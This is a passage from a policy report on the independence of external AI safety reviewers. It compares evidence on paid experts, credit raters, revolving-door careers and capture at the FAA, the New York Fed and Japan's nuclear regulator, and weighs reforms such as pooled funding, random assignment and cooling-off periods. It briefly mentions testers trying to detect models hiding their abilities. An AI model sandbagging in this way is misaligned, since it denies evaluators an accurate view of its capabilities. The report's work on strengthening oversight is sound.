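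In one experiment, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Some agents received a flat fee, some received a share of their client's gains, and some hoped that the client would reward them with more business. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private estimates. In the other experiment, every agent received the same flat fee, and the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. The sellers' agents averaged $16.5 million and the buyers' agents $11.3 million. This smaller gap didn't depend significantly on whether agent and client had chatted, sat side by side in silence or never met. Agents thought that their role had shifted their estimates by about $1 million or less, but their estimates differed from the panel's by about $2.5 million in their own client's favour.

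Each experiment had only 56 agents, spread over six groups, so Moore and colleagues can't rule out that the type of pay matters, but they found bias even when agents received a flat fee. OpenAI says it never makes its testers' pay depend on the result. This removes one source of pressure, but the experiments suggest testers may still favour the company that hired them.

A study of courtroom experts comes closer to real professional work. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous certain sex offenders were. The experts believed the consultation was genuine. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, they had agreed to review files for a state agency in exchange for free training,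 and they met a real lawyer when they returned weeks later. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence, but all scored the same four offenders.

Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had, though not every expert showed this bias. The largest difference for any one offender was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, the average expert on the prosecution's side would have scored that offender higher than about 80% of the experts on the defence's side.

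*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reports that the experts used two well-known scoring tools and that the bias was stronger with the one that left more to their judgement. An overall verdict that an AI system's risk is "very low" is mostly judgement, so it should be more vulnerable than standard AI tests that a program can score, but developers and regulators act on the overall verdict.

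Otzipka and Volbert tested whether a more disciplined method reduces experts' bias toward the side that hires them. They gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case and told each participant that the defence, the other side or the court had hired them. Half had to set out rival explanations in a grid and check each piece of evidence against all of them. Participants rated the child's statement about equally credible whoever had hired them, but those hired by the defence gave more weight to evidence against it than those hired by the other side. The grid made no significant difference. The task was online, paid a few euros, and had fewer participants than planned, so it is weaker evidence than Murrie's experiment. It suggests that asking reviewers to reason more carefully may not remove a bias toward whoever hired them.

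Experts also choose their cases. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, analysed answers from 206 forensic psychologists in US jurisdictions with the death penalty. Most would take a capital case from either side, but 20% would refuse all such work and 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution. That last group opposed the death penalty most strongly, and nobody would work only for the prosecution. So a reviewer's report may favour whoever hired her because she already held those views. AI reviewers also choose their field, and people who fear the technology may be keener to test it, which would bias reviews against developers. Changing who pays reviewers wouldn't correct either bias.

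### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, and the bank or company selling the debt usually pays for the rating. In the years before the 2008 crash, banks packaged loans into complicated securities and asked the agencies to rate them AAA, the top rating. The policy researcher Keller Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an agency's employee doubted a package deserved AAA, the bank would go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies were licensed by the government, but he argues that any penalty for a bad rating was years away and too small to threaten them, while turning down business would have lost them customers immediately.

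Scholl makes an argument but doesn't measure how often banks shopped around. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues summarise give some quantitative support for this argument. One of them, Griffin and Tang (2011), studied a single agency where one team rated packaged debts for clients and another monitored the ratings afterwards. The monitoring team judged the debts more accurately, and later downgrades were more likely where the two teams differed most. This suggests that the agency had staff who could produce more accurate ratings than the ones it sold, but it doesn't prove that money caused the difference, since the monitors may also have had newer information.

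Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the debt issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. If that agency simply had weaker analysts, the gap shouldn't have depended on how much it stood to earn.

These studies don't show that skill is unimportant. They all used tasks that competent people could do, so the researchers could see what else changed their answers. Reviewers of frontier models often can't do the task well even with no client to please. For example, AISI's blue team accused three harmless models of hiding their abilities, and independent pay would not have helped the team.

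### How AI reviewers are paid

METR says on its website that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, its reviews of developers' reports or its model evaluations. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have given it access and free tokens to use their models, which it does for evaluations, research and engineering. METR could therefore lose its access, but not a fee.

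Some outside reviewers work for pay, which OpenAI offers its outside testers, and some, like Accenture, have other business with the developer. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many private assessors are small, so they can come to depend on a regular contract from one AI company. Assessors who used to work for a developer may also own shares in it that they can't yet sell.

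METR gets most of its funding from philanthropy, which Koivula and Tlaie consider too unpredictable to support the whole field. Philanthropy could also bring industry money back in, since a donor who made a fortune at an AI company, or still holds its shares, gains when the company does well. METR's statement about compensation covers what companies pay for its work, but not the source of its donors' wealth. If some of that money did come from developers' staff, the effect would be hard to predict, because donors who think like the employees who signed July's open letter about losing control of AI might want the strictest reviewers they can find.

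Under several bills, AI developers would typically select and pay their own auditors, as plants did in Gujarat under the old rules. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes proposals under which the state sets safety outcomes and licenses private verification organisations to certify companies against them. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would require the largest developers to hire one of these organisations. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot in which up to five of them could certify companies, and a certificate would help a company in court.

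Supporters think that competition between verifiers will produce better tests. Scholl expects it to produce quick, cheap reviews that only meet the government's minimum. Even *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the model, argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and that a competitive market suits voluntary schemes better than mandatory ones.

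### Changing who pays and who chooses

Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate would be roughly $10 million to $50 million a year per company. Four companies would together contribute between $40 million and $200 million a year, a range that includes AISI's present budget.

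The best evidence for a fund of this kind comes from Gujarat, but the auditors there didn't get their money from the industry. If contributions were voluntary, a company unhappy with its assessment could stop paying, and the fund's managers would know that. A compulsory levy would remove this threat, but the companies would still share an interest in a lenient fund, especially if industry representatives advised it, as Koivula and Tlaie propose. A fund would also do little for METR, which doesn't take fees. METR would benefit more from a guarantee that it can see the next model regardless of what it wrote about the last one.

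An outside body could provide that guarantee by choosing the reviewer and requiring the developer to admit them. Assigning reviewers at random would also stop developers from shopping for one they like. The Gujarat experiment directly supports random assignment, although only as part of a package of reforms. Scholl objects that it would destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve. That would be a serious loss only if verifiers would otherwise compete on the quality of their tests, and in Gujarat the auditors had competed on price.

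The shortage of reviewers is a bigger obstacle. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the first year, and more wanted to join the new scheme than it could use. There is no such surplus in AI, and reviewers specialise. SecureBio's knowledge of pathogens, for example, wouldn't help it assess a model's hacking skills. For some questions, a lottery might have only one entrant. Duflo and colleagues note that assignments should last more than a year when an auditor needs a long time to learn about a client, but a reviewer who spends longer inside one company has more time to absorb its outlook.

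Because qualified reviewers are scarce, they have some protection against capture. A developer that needs a credible assessment can't easily replace METR with a more lenient reviewer, so it has less freedom to choose its reviewer than the Gujarat plants had to choose their auditors. But where review is voluntary, the developer can choose not to be reviewed.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines several of these ideas in a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the companies that join, and assign an auditor to each audit. Its resemblance to the Gujarat scheme counts in its favour. But companies could stay out, and those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to do so. The proposal also acknowledges that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent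 of politics, so a clearinghouse could face the same political pressure as CAISSI.

Accreditation standards are also hard to set when reviewers are few, because strict standards would exclude some of the people now doing the work and loose ones would certify people who can't do it. In Gujarat, every auditor who invented readings had met the official technical requirements.

Rechecks get less attention in these proposals, although they gave the Gujarat auditors a reason to be accurate once their pay was secure. For AI, a second team could repeat a random fifth of a reviewer's tests, or reviewers could be given models with planted flaws and have the number they found published. Either method would also expose reviewers who lack skill, which central payment can't do. However, a second team can reproduce a test score or a jailbreak far more easily than it can confirm that a model is safe overall,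 and rechecks would take scarce staff away from new reviews. AISI could perhaps recheck private evaluators' work, as the engineering colleges, which never competed with the auditors, did in Gujarat.

AI Frontiers favors putting an insurer's own money at risk. If the law required developers to carry liability insurance, an insurer would have to pay for harm from any danger it overlooked, so it would want an accurate assessment and would choose its own assessors. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, cites a precedent from 1752, when Benjamin Franklin founded a mutual fire insurer in Philadelphia that encouraged building in brick and spread fire prevention methods.

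None of the studies of paid reviewers tested insurers, though the credit rating agencies show what can happen when reviewers bear little of the loss from their mistakes. Insurers in Franklin's Philadelphia also had plenty of fires to learn from, while today's insurers lack figures on how often AI causes losses and how large they are. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports this lack of data and finds that insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. It also warns that a catastrophe could cause losses in many places at once, more than private insurers could absorb. It urges Congress to prepare a federal backstop, which would leave insurers with the least at stake in the worst disasters.

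An insurer would also have to recruit people able to judge a frontier model from the same small group as METR, AISI and the developers. That shortage is a bigger obstacle to random assignment and rechecks, which both need spare reviewers, than to changing how existing reviewers are paid and protected. In Gujarat, many of the existing audit firms reported more honestly once the plants no longer controlled their pay, so the researchers did not have to train better auditors.

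## Studies of careers that cross between reviewer and firm

The Gujarat experiment took auditors' fees out of the plants' control, but a firm can also reward a reviewer by offering her a job later. The revolving door is the movement of staff between reviewing bodies and the firms they review. Research cited in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* found that 38% of the American insurance commissioners who served between 2000 and 2018 moved to the insurance industry after their terms.

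Economists disagree about how the prospect of a job at a firm affects a reviewer. Under the favour hypothesis, she goes easy on firms that might hire her. Under the skill hypothesis, firms want people who are good at the work, so she works harder to learn it and show her ability, and may end up stricter than a colleague who plans to stay.

Comparing reviewers who left with reviewers who stayed can't show whether the prospect of a job affects how reviewers behave, because the ablest people may both do better work and get more offers. Comparing how the same reviewer treated the firm that later hired her and other firms helps, as does a separate check on whether she was right. Changes in job openings that she doesn't control also help, because her behaviour should change with them if job prospects influence it.

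### Bank regulators and prosecutors

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses 34,064 CVs of people who had worked for an American bank regulator, collected from a professional networking site. Slightly more regulators left for the private sector at times and in states where their agency was punishing banks severely, whereas fewer should have left if regulators were trading leniency for jobs. Many more people also joined the regulators at those times, and strict enforcement was linked about six times as strongly to joining as to leaving.

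That counts against the favour hypothesis, but the test is too coarse to detect an examiner who went easy on one bank, and Lucca and colleagues call the evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent". They think it fits a different explanation, in which regulators prefer strict or complicated rules because knowing them will be worth money later. That would also distort regulation, but not in the industry's favour.

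In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) used court records to trace 336 lawyers who had worked for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, on 284 civil cases about false accounting. By the end of the study, 31% had left for private law firms. The researchers measured how tough each lawyer was by the damages the SEC collected, whether a criminal case followed, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive personally.

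SEC lawyers who later joined private firms won larger damages in cases that involved damages, and otherwise did about the same as their colleagues. The toughest were those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile on this measure, rather than a typical one, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% rise in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% rise in the likelihood of charges against the chief executive. But lawyers who later joined these firms were weaker on some measures of enforcement if they worked in Washington, close to the SEC's leadership, or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff.

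The study covers only cases that the SEC chose to bring, so it would miss a lawyer who dropped an investigation as a favour to a future employer's client, as deHaan and colleagues acknowledge. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, makes the same complaint in *Dangerous Liaisons*. The researchers looked for indirect signs of such favours in heavily publicised cases, which the SEC would have found hard to drop, and found none. The gap still matters for AI, because a reviewer could favour a developer by leaving out a test.

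### Patent examiners and credit analysts

The strongest evidence for the favour hypothesis comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, which assigns each application more or less at random to an examiner in a specialised unit. The law firms that handle most applications also hire examiners, often for much more than the government pays. A supervisor has to approve each junior examiner's decisions but usually doesn't have time to check them.

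Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million decisions by patent examiners to the examiners' later jobs. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in the grant rate. The gap remained when the researchers compared decisions by the same examiner. Examiners also granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms that might have hired them, namely those in the same postcode as their eventual employer.

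Other results make it unlikely that examiners favoured these firms because they admired them for good reasons. The gap was widest in years when firms were hiring, and three times as many examiners found private jobs in a good year like 2005 as in a bad one like 2009. Later patents cited the favoured patents 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that they were weaker inventions. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that an unspoken understanding or a social norm would produce the same results as an explicit deal.

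Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, found a similar pattern among credit analysts. Measured against other agencies' ratings, analysts inflated their ratings of the firm they were about to join, but not of the other firms they rated. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the effect at roughly 10% of a standard deviation in the ratings, which they call modest.

Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, found both effects at one rating agency, Moody's. She followed 245 analysts and 24,406 of their ratings of packaged debts from 2000 to 2009. A separate team at Moody's later corrected the ratings, so she could measure accuracy in a way the analysts couldn't influence. Of these analysts, 27% went on to a prestigious investment bank that sold debts rated by Moody's, and 13% joined one whose deals they had rated themselves.

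An analyst one standard deviation more accurate than average was 78% more likely to move to one of these banks, a difference of 5.5 percentage points. The prospect of a job also seemed to make analysts work harder. Kempf identified times when an analyst's chances of moving rose for reasons outside the analyst's control, using changes in the banks' demand for staff and, separately, the departures of colleagues who had started in the same year. Accuracy improved by 38% to 44% for each standard deviation increase in the likelihood of moving. But analysts who were generous about a particular bank's deals were more likely to get a job at that bank, although general optimism didn't help.

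All these analysts worked for an agency whose ratings of packaged debt proved badly wrong in 2008. Kempf's measure compares each analyst's accuracy with that of colleagues, so the whole group could still have been too lenient.

### Why the results differ

A 2017 draft by Kempf suggests that the results depend on what a study compares. Studies that compare people who left with people who stayed, regardless of whether they had dealt with their future employer, tend to find that the revolving door does no harm or some good, while studies of whether a reviewer favoured the firm that later hired her tend to find that she did.

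| Reviewers | What the researchers compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Bank regulators (Lucca and colleagues) | Departures in strict and lenient periods | Slightly more departures when enforcement was strict |
| SEC lawyers (deHaan and colleagues) | Lawyers who left and lawyers who stayed | Tougher outcomes for those who joined specialist defence firms |
| Patent examiners (Tabakovic and Wollmann) | The future employer and other firms | 12.6% to 17.6% more patents for the future employer |
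| Credit analysts (Cornaggia and colleagues) | The future employer and other firms | Inflated ratings for the future employer only |
| Credit analysts (Kempf) | Both | More accuracy overall, and some generosity towards the future employer |

The employers also want different things. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC gains from hiring a prosecutor who was hard on defendants and knows how the SEC builds a case. A law firm that applies for patents gains directly when an examiner grants them. AI reviewers are closer to the patent examiners, because the developer that might hire a reviewer is often the one whose model she is testing.

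Two further differences between Kempf's analysts and AI reviewers affect the risk of favouritism in opposite directions. Most of the banks that hired Kempf's analysts had not recently dealt with them, so an analyst did better by being accurate for everyone than by flattering one bank. An AI tester at a government institute may examine nearly every leading developer, which leaves few possible employers she hasn't reviewed. However, a developer hiring a safety researcher wants someone who can find real faults, so a reputation for missing them would hurt her. AI reviewers may well show a moderate favour effect, but nobody has measured it.

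### AI reviewers who have worked for developers

People have moved between reviewers and firms in both directions. Paul Christiano of the American institute, Jade Leung of AISI and Beth Barnes of METR had all worked at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, later joined Anthropic. Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed had come from reviewing bodies, Tomek Korbak from AISI and Mikita Balesni from Apollo Research.

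A few well-known examples can't show how common such moves are, but they fit von Knebel's claim that the expertise needed to govern frontier AI is almost entirely inside the companies. A body that refused to hire anyone who had worked for a developer would exclude many of the people best able to interpret a training log.

The American government removed one reviewer, CAISI director Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight*. Anthropic was already in dispute with the administration, and in February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

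Burns's four days at the centre were too few to show how he would have treated Anthropic, his former employer. If the worry had been bias, he could have recused himself from decisions about the company. The centre wasn't applying a general rule against developers' former staff, since Christiano was still its head of AI safety in July, according to Transformer. The accounts fit political hostility to one company better than concern about capture.

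### Shares and takeovers

A former employee may still own shares in her old company. If Dr Osei held $2 million of a developer's shares and her negative report cut the company's value by 5%, she would lose $100,000, about half the top salary on AISI's scale. Unlike a possible future job, the shares already give her a stake in the result when she writes the report.

Shares can also bias a reviewer against a developer. If Osei owned Anthropic shares while reviewing an OpenAI model, she might profit from a delay at OpenAI. A rule that only stopped people from reviewing their former employer would not prevent this. None of the revolving-door studies above measured what reviewers owned, so the size of either effect is unknown.

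A developer can also hire a whole reviewing organisation by buying it, as OpenAI reportedly considered doing with Goodfire. A sale could pay the owners far more than they could earn in fees, but only if they please one particular buyer. Kempf found favours in that situation. Goodfire mostly helps OpenAI's own engineers, so bias there would do limited damage. METR has no shares to sell because it is a nonprofit.

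### What exclusion would cost

The two invented reviewers from the theory section roughly illustrate the trade-off between expertise and capture risk. Suppose the better one, whose test flags 95% of unsafe models, learned her job at a developer and would like to go back, while the weaker one, whose test flags 80%, has never worked for a developer and does not want to.

About 37% of the patent applications in Tabakovic and Wollmann's data failed, so an examiner whose grant rate was 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher was approving roughly a quarter to a third of the applications that would otherwise have failed. If the better reviewer overlooked a third of the models she should have flagged, and a wrong release is 20 times as bad as a wrong block, the weighted total of her mistakes over 2,000 models would rise from 195 to about 800. The total for the weaker but impartial reviewer would be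 780. If a wrong release is three times as bad, the totals would be about 170 for the better, biased reviewer and 440 for the weaker, impartial one.

So at high stakes, favouritism as strong as the patent examiners' would cancel out a large advantage in skill, but at lower stakes the expert is still a much better choice. The example is biased against the expert because it assumes she favours every developer and overlooks serious faults as readily as borderline ones. But it may also overstate her skill, since nobody has measured how much working at a developer improves a reviewer's judgement.

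### Waiting periods

A cooling-off period makes people wait before they take up work that would create a conflict. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the "Revolving Door" in Cabinet Departments* explains that American rules restrict how former officials may represent others before the government, but these rules don't stop them from taking the job. A former official can never represent a private party on a specific matter she handled in office, and certain senior officials may not lobby for a year after leaving.

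When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not appear before the SEC for a year but could still advise colleagues behind the scenes, according to POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*. Under a similar rule, a government tester could join an AI developer and help it prepare its next model for tests run by her former colleagues.

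Sheila Bair, a former head of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for financial institutions they had regulated, PBS reported. Kempf's results are evidence against such a broad ban, because it would remove much of the incentive to be accurate. She suggests that barring analysts only from firms they have recently rated would do less harm. For an AI tester who has recently examined all the leading developers, though, the narrow rule would have nearly the same effect as the broad one.

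Waiting periods seem to matter to the people they cover. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, studied payroll data on 22 million American federal employees. Post-employment restrictions start at a certain salary, and salaries bunch just below it, which suggests that some employees give up pay to keep private jobs open. The researchers estimate that removing the restrictions would make regulators almost 3% more lenient, while tightening them would shrink the supply of government workers by only 0.14%, according to Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*.

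On those figures, governments exaggerate how many people a stricter rule would put off. But the estimate is an average over the federal workforce, and frontier developers aren't trying to hire most federal workers. The median stay at the bank regulators was six years, and Lucca and colleagues found that the most educated staff left about two years sooner than the rest. They also found that 88% of those who joined in 1988 stayed for three years or more, compared with 64% of those who joined two decades later. A two-year wait would be especially unattractive to a researcher on one of the short "tours of duty" that the White House science director wants, because the wait could last longer than the job.

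An institute could reduce the burden of a waiting period by paying departing staff during it. Six months on the top AISI salary comes to £72,500, so 20 departures a year at that level would cost £1.45 million, or about 2% of the institute's budget. The pay wouldn't match what a developer offers, but the expense would be small compared with the harm from a captured review.

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, so that people would also wait before moving from a developer to an audit firm. The evidence for a wait in that direction is thinner. In 195 pairings of a lawyer with a case, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and the others. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive and raise a different worry. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and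 Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) summarises it as cultural bias among the heads of the SEC's divisions. A waiting period wouldn't change a recruit's outlook much, but her knowledge of the latest training methods, which is the reason to hire her, would go out of date.

### Standing aside, selling shares and looking back

American ethics rules require officials who are negotiating for a job to stand aside from particular decisions (recusal), according to Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*. But favouritism may start before then. The patent examiners favoured firms that never hired them, presumably before any negotiation, and some research that von Knebel cites found that commissioners who later joined an industry became more supportive of it throughout their last year in office.

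An institute also loses more from a recusal when it has few firms to review. If Burns had stayed on but been recused from matters involving Anthropic, CAISI's director would have had no part in its work on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two months later. A large institute can reassign the work, but a small one may have nobody else who understands it.

Selling shares, by contrast, removes a conflict of interest while letting the expert keep reviewing. It is the least objectionable remedy, and nothing in the studies of career moves suggests it would make reviewers less skilled. The practical obstacle is that staff of private companies often can't sell when they want to. In that case, a reviewing body could publish the holding, keep the person off reviews of that developer and its close rivals, and require a sale at the first opportunity.

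The European Union's AI Act combines several of these measures for its scientific panel. The Commission must choose experts who are independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, each expert must publish a declaration of interests, and the AI Office must have procedures for managing conflicts. Most members keep other jobs, so a ban on current ties is easier to enforce than it would be for full-time testers. But the Act itself sets no waiting period for people who recently left a developer, and a declaration of interests can't cover jobs that members hope to get later.

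Since 2010, American law has required credit rating agencies to disclose when an analyst moves to a company she helped to rate, and to review her ratings. An AI institute could likewise disclose such moves and have a colleague repeat or reread a departing tester's last year of work on the developer she is joining. This takes no work until someone leaves, doesn't stop anyone from taking the job, and lets the remaining testers know that their work would be checked if they made a similar move. According to Kempf's draft, the disclosures also let Cornaggia and colleagues find the inflated ratings, and a similar study of AI reviewers would need the same kind of record of who went where.

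## Reviewers in other industries who deferred, and some who did not

Studies of fees and careers can show that a group of reviewers favoured the firms they checked, but not how an individual reviewer came to defer. Official inquiries can sometimes show this, because investigators read emails and question the people who wrote them.

### Boeing's software and the aviation regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the new airliners then crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after collecting about 600,000 pages of records and holding two dozen official interviews. They blamed Boeing's engineering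 and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which they attributed to regulatory capture.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft unstable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring its angle to the oncoming air. In both crashes that sensor sent false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

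The FAA may delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees, called authorized representatives. They act for the FAA, but the manufacturer pays and supervises them. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to supervise some 1,500 representatives. This is hard to reconcile with Stein and colleagues' description of officials in American aviation as heavily involved in every step of an audit.

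The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reconstructed several things that Boeing's staff knew or decided while the FAA was reviewing the aircraft:

- In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds.
- In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. An authorized representative concurred.
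- In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail further at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.
- In June 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation. His colleagues discounted them, and he did not tell the FAA.

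At least four representatives knew about the simulator test. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA about it, and no rule required them to.

Boeing had a strong reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA made pilots of the older 737 train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

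Some Boeing managers also lacked the facts. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the 2016 redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted slowly to it. Knowledge at Boeing was spread among people who did not all talk to each other, so a reviewer who asked only the person in charge would have learned little. The same may be true at an AI developer.

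The committee's staff think that FAA specialists would probably have spotted the danger if they had known the details. So the main problem with MCAS was evidence dependence. But delegation had also weakened the FAA's expertise. An international panel that the FAA commissioned thought FAA engineers might have lacked the technical insight to assess the MAX because they had been so little involved.

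Capture better explains other decisions. FAA specialists judged that Boeing's designs involving a rudder cable in the MAX and lightning protection in the 787 were unsafe or broke the rules, but their managers sided with Boeing. The specialists had the evidence and understood it, so neither ignorance nor dependence can explain these decisions. In a draft survey from 2020, 56% of staff in the FAA's certification service thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

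The representatives are also a test of Thomas's proposal that AI developers lend their own experts to an industry regulator. They brought expertise, and some saw the problem years before the crashes, but they raised it with their employer and not with the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing's procedures also made it harder for them to speak directly to FAA staff, a restriction similar to OpenAI's list of approved contacts for Apollo.

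### Examiners inside the big banks

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the largest American banks, partly through examiners who work in the banks' offices. Anthropic cited this kind of supervision as a model when it gave METR's researchers desks and computers.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had not done more to prevent it. Beim interviewed staff and reported in 2009 that examiners had access to the banks' records and managers and had often noticed what was going wrong, but gave way when they had to decide whether to press the bank. Staff were afraid to contradict their superiors, and the search for consensus weakened findings. Beim also described excessive deference to the bankers, and one supervisor told him of seeing capture set in within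 three weeks on the job.

After being advised to hire people who would argue, the New York Fed took on a group of specialists in October 2011, including a lawyer, Carmen Segarra, whom it assigned to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change the finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, citing her performance, and denied that the dismissal had anything to do with the finding. A judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014 on legal grounds without deciding whose account was true.

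Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of them that year. In one recording, examiners had just questioned Goldman about a transaction that a senior supervisor considered legal but shady. Some examiners worried they had been too aggressive and that Goldman might be less willing to tell them about such deals in future.

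The recordings don't establish why the New York Fed dismissed Segarra, and no official inquiry has ruled on it. Beim's report is stronger evidence, because the New York Fed commissioned it and had no obvious reason to invite an unflattering answer. But his interviewees already knew how the crisis had ended and may have remembered their earlier doubts as clearer than they were.

Of the four explanations, outlook fits this case best, though dependence also explains part of it. The examiners had enough skill and access, and the banks did not pay them. But they worked among the bankers every day and relied on them to be candid. The reviewers of the Hugging Face attack admitted to a similar worry about losing developers' cooperation.

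### Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the electricity at the power company TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission. Its ten members included two doctors, two lawyers, a seismologist, a diplomat and a local resident, and they held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*.

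beSpacific's *Report* quotes the commission as calling the accident "manmade" and the result of collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The commission blamed organisations and rules that supported "faulty rationales for decisions and actions", and said the competence of particular individuals was not the root cause. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the commission described the relationship between TEPCO and the main regulator, NISA, as regulatory capture.

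By the commission's account, NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant could cut off all its power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing to prepare for this, yet gave it no specific instructions. Years earlier, another government body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had told the power companies that they need not plan for a long loss of all electricity. It then asked the companies to write the justification for that decision.

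NISA had already reached its conclusion when the firm supplied the reasons for it. This was more than evidence dependence, because NISA had the crucial fact for five years and did not act on it.

Money seems to have played a smaller part than the structure of government. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so a regulator who found a serious fault would also embarrass the ministry. Officials had long assured the public that the plants were safe, and strict new rules would have implied that those assurances were wrong. The commission also thought the regulators lacked expertise, which was part of the problem but doesn't explain their inaction on the tsunami risk.

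In the English edition, the commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also blamed habits he considered typical of Japanese culture, such as a reluctance to question authority. This is the weakest part of the diagnosis, because the FAA and the New York Fed, both American institutions, also deferred. The English edition, the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, contains only selected parts of the Japanese report, which is the official version.

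### The certificates behind Grenfell Tower's cladding

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people in June 2017. It spread up the outside of the building through Arconic's Reynobond 55 PE cladding panels, which had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report* says Arconic had held test data on the panels since early 2005. The public inquiry concluded in its final report, published in September 2024, that the data showed the panels burned dangerously when folded into cassettes, as they were at Grenfell, and that Arconic had concealed this.

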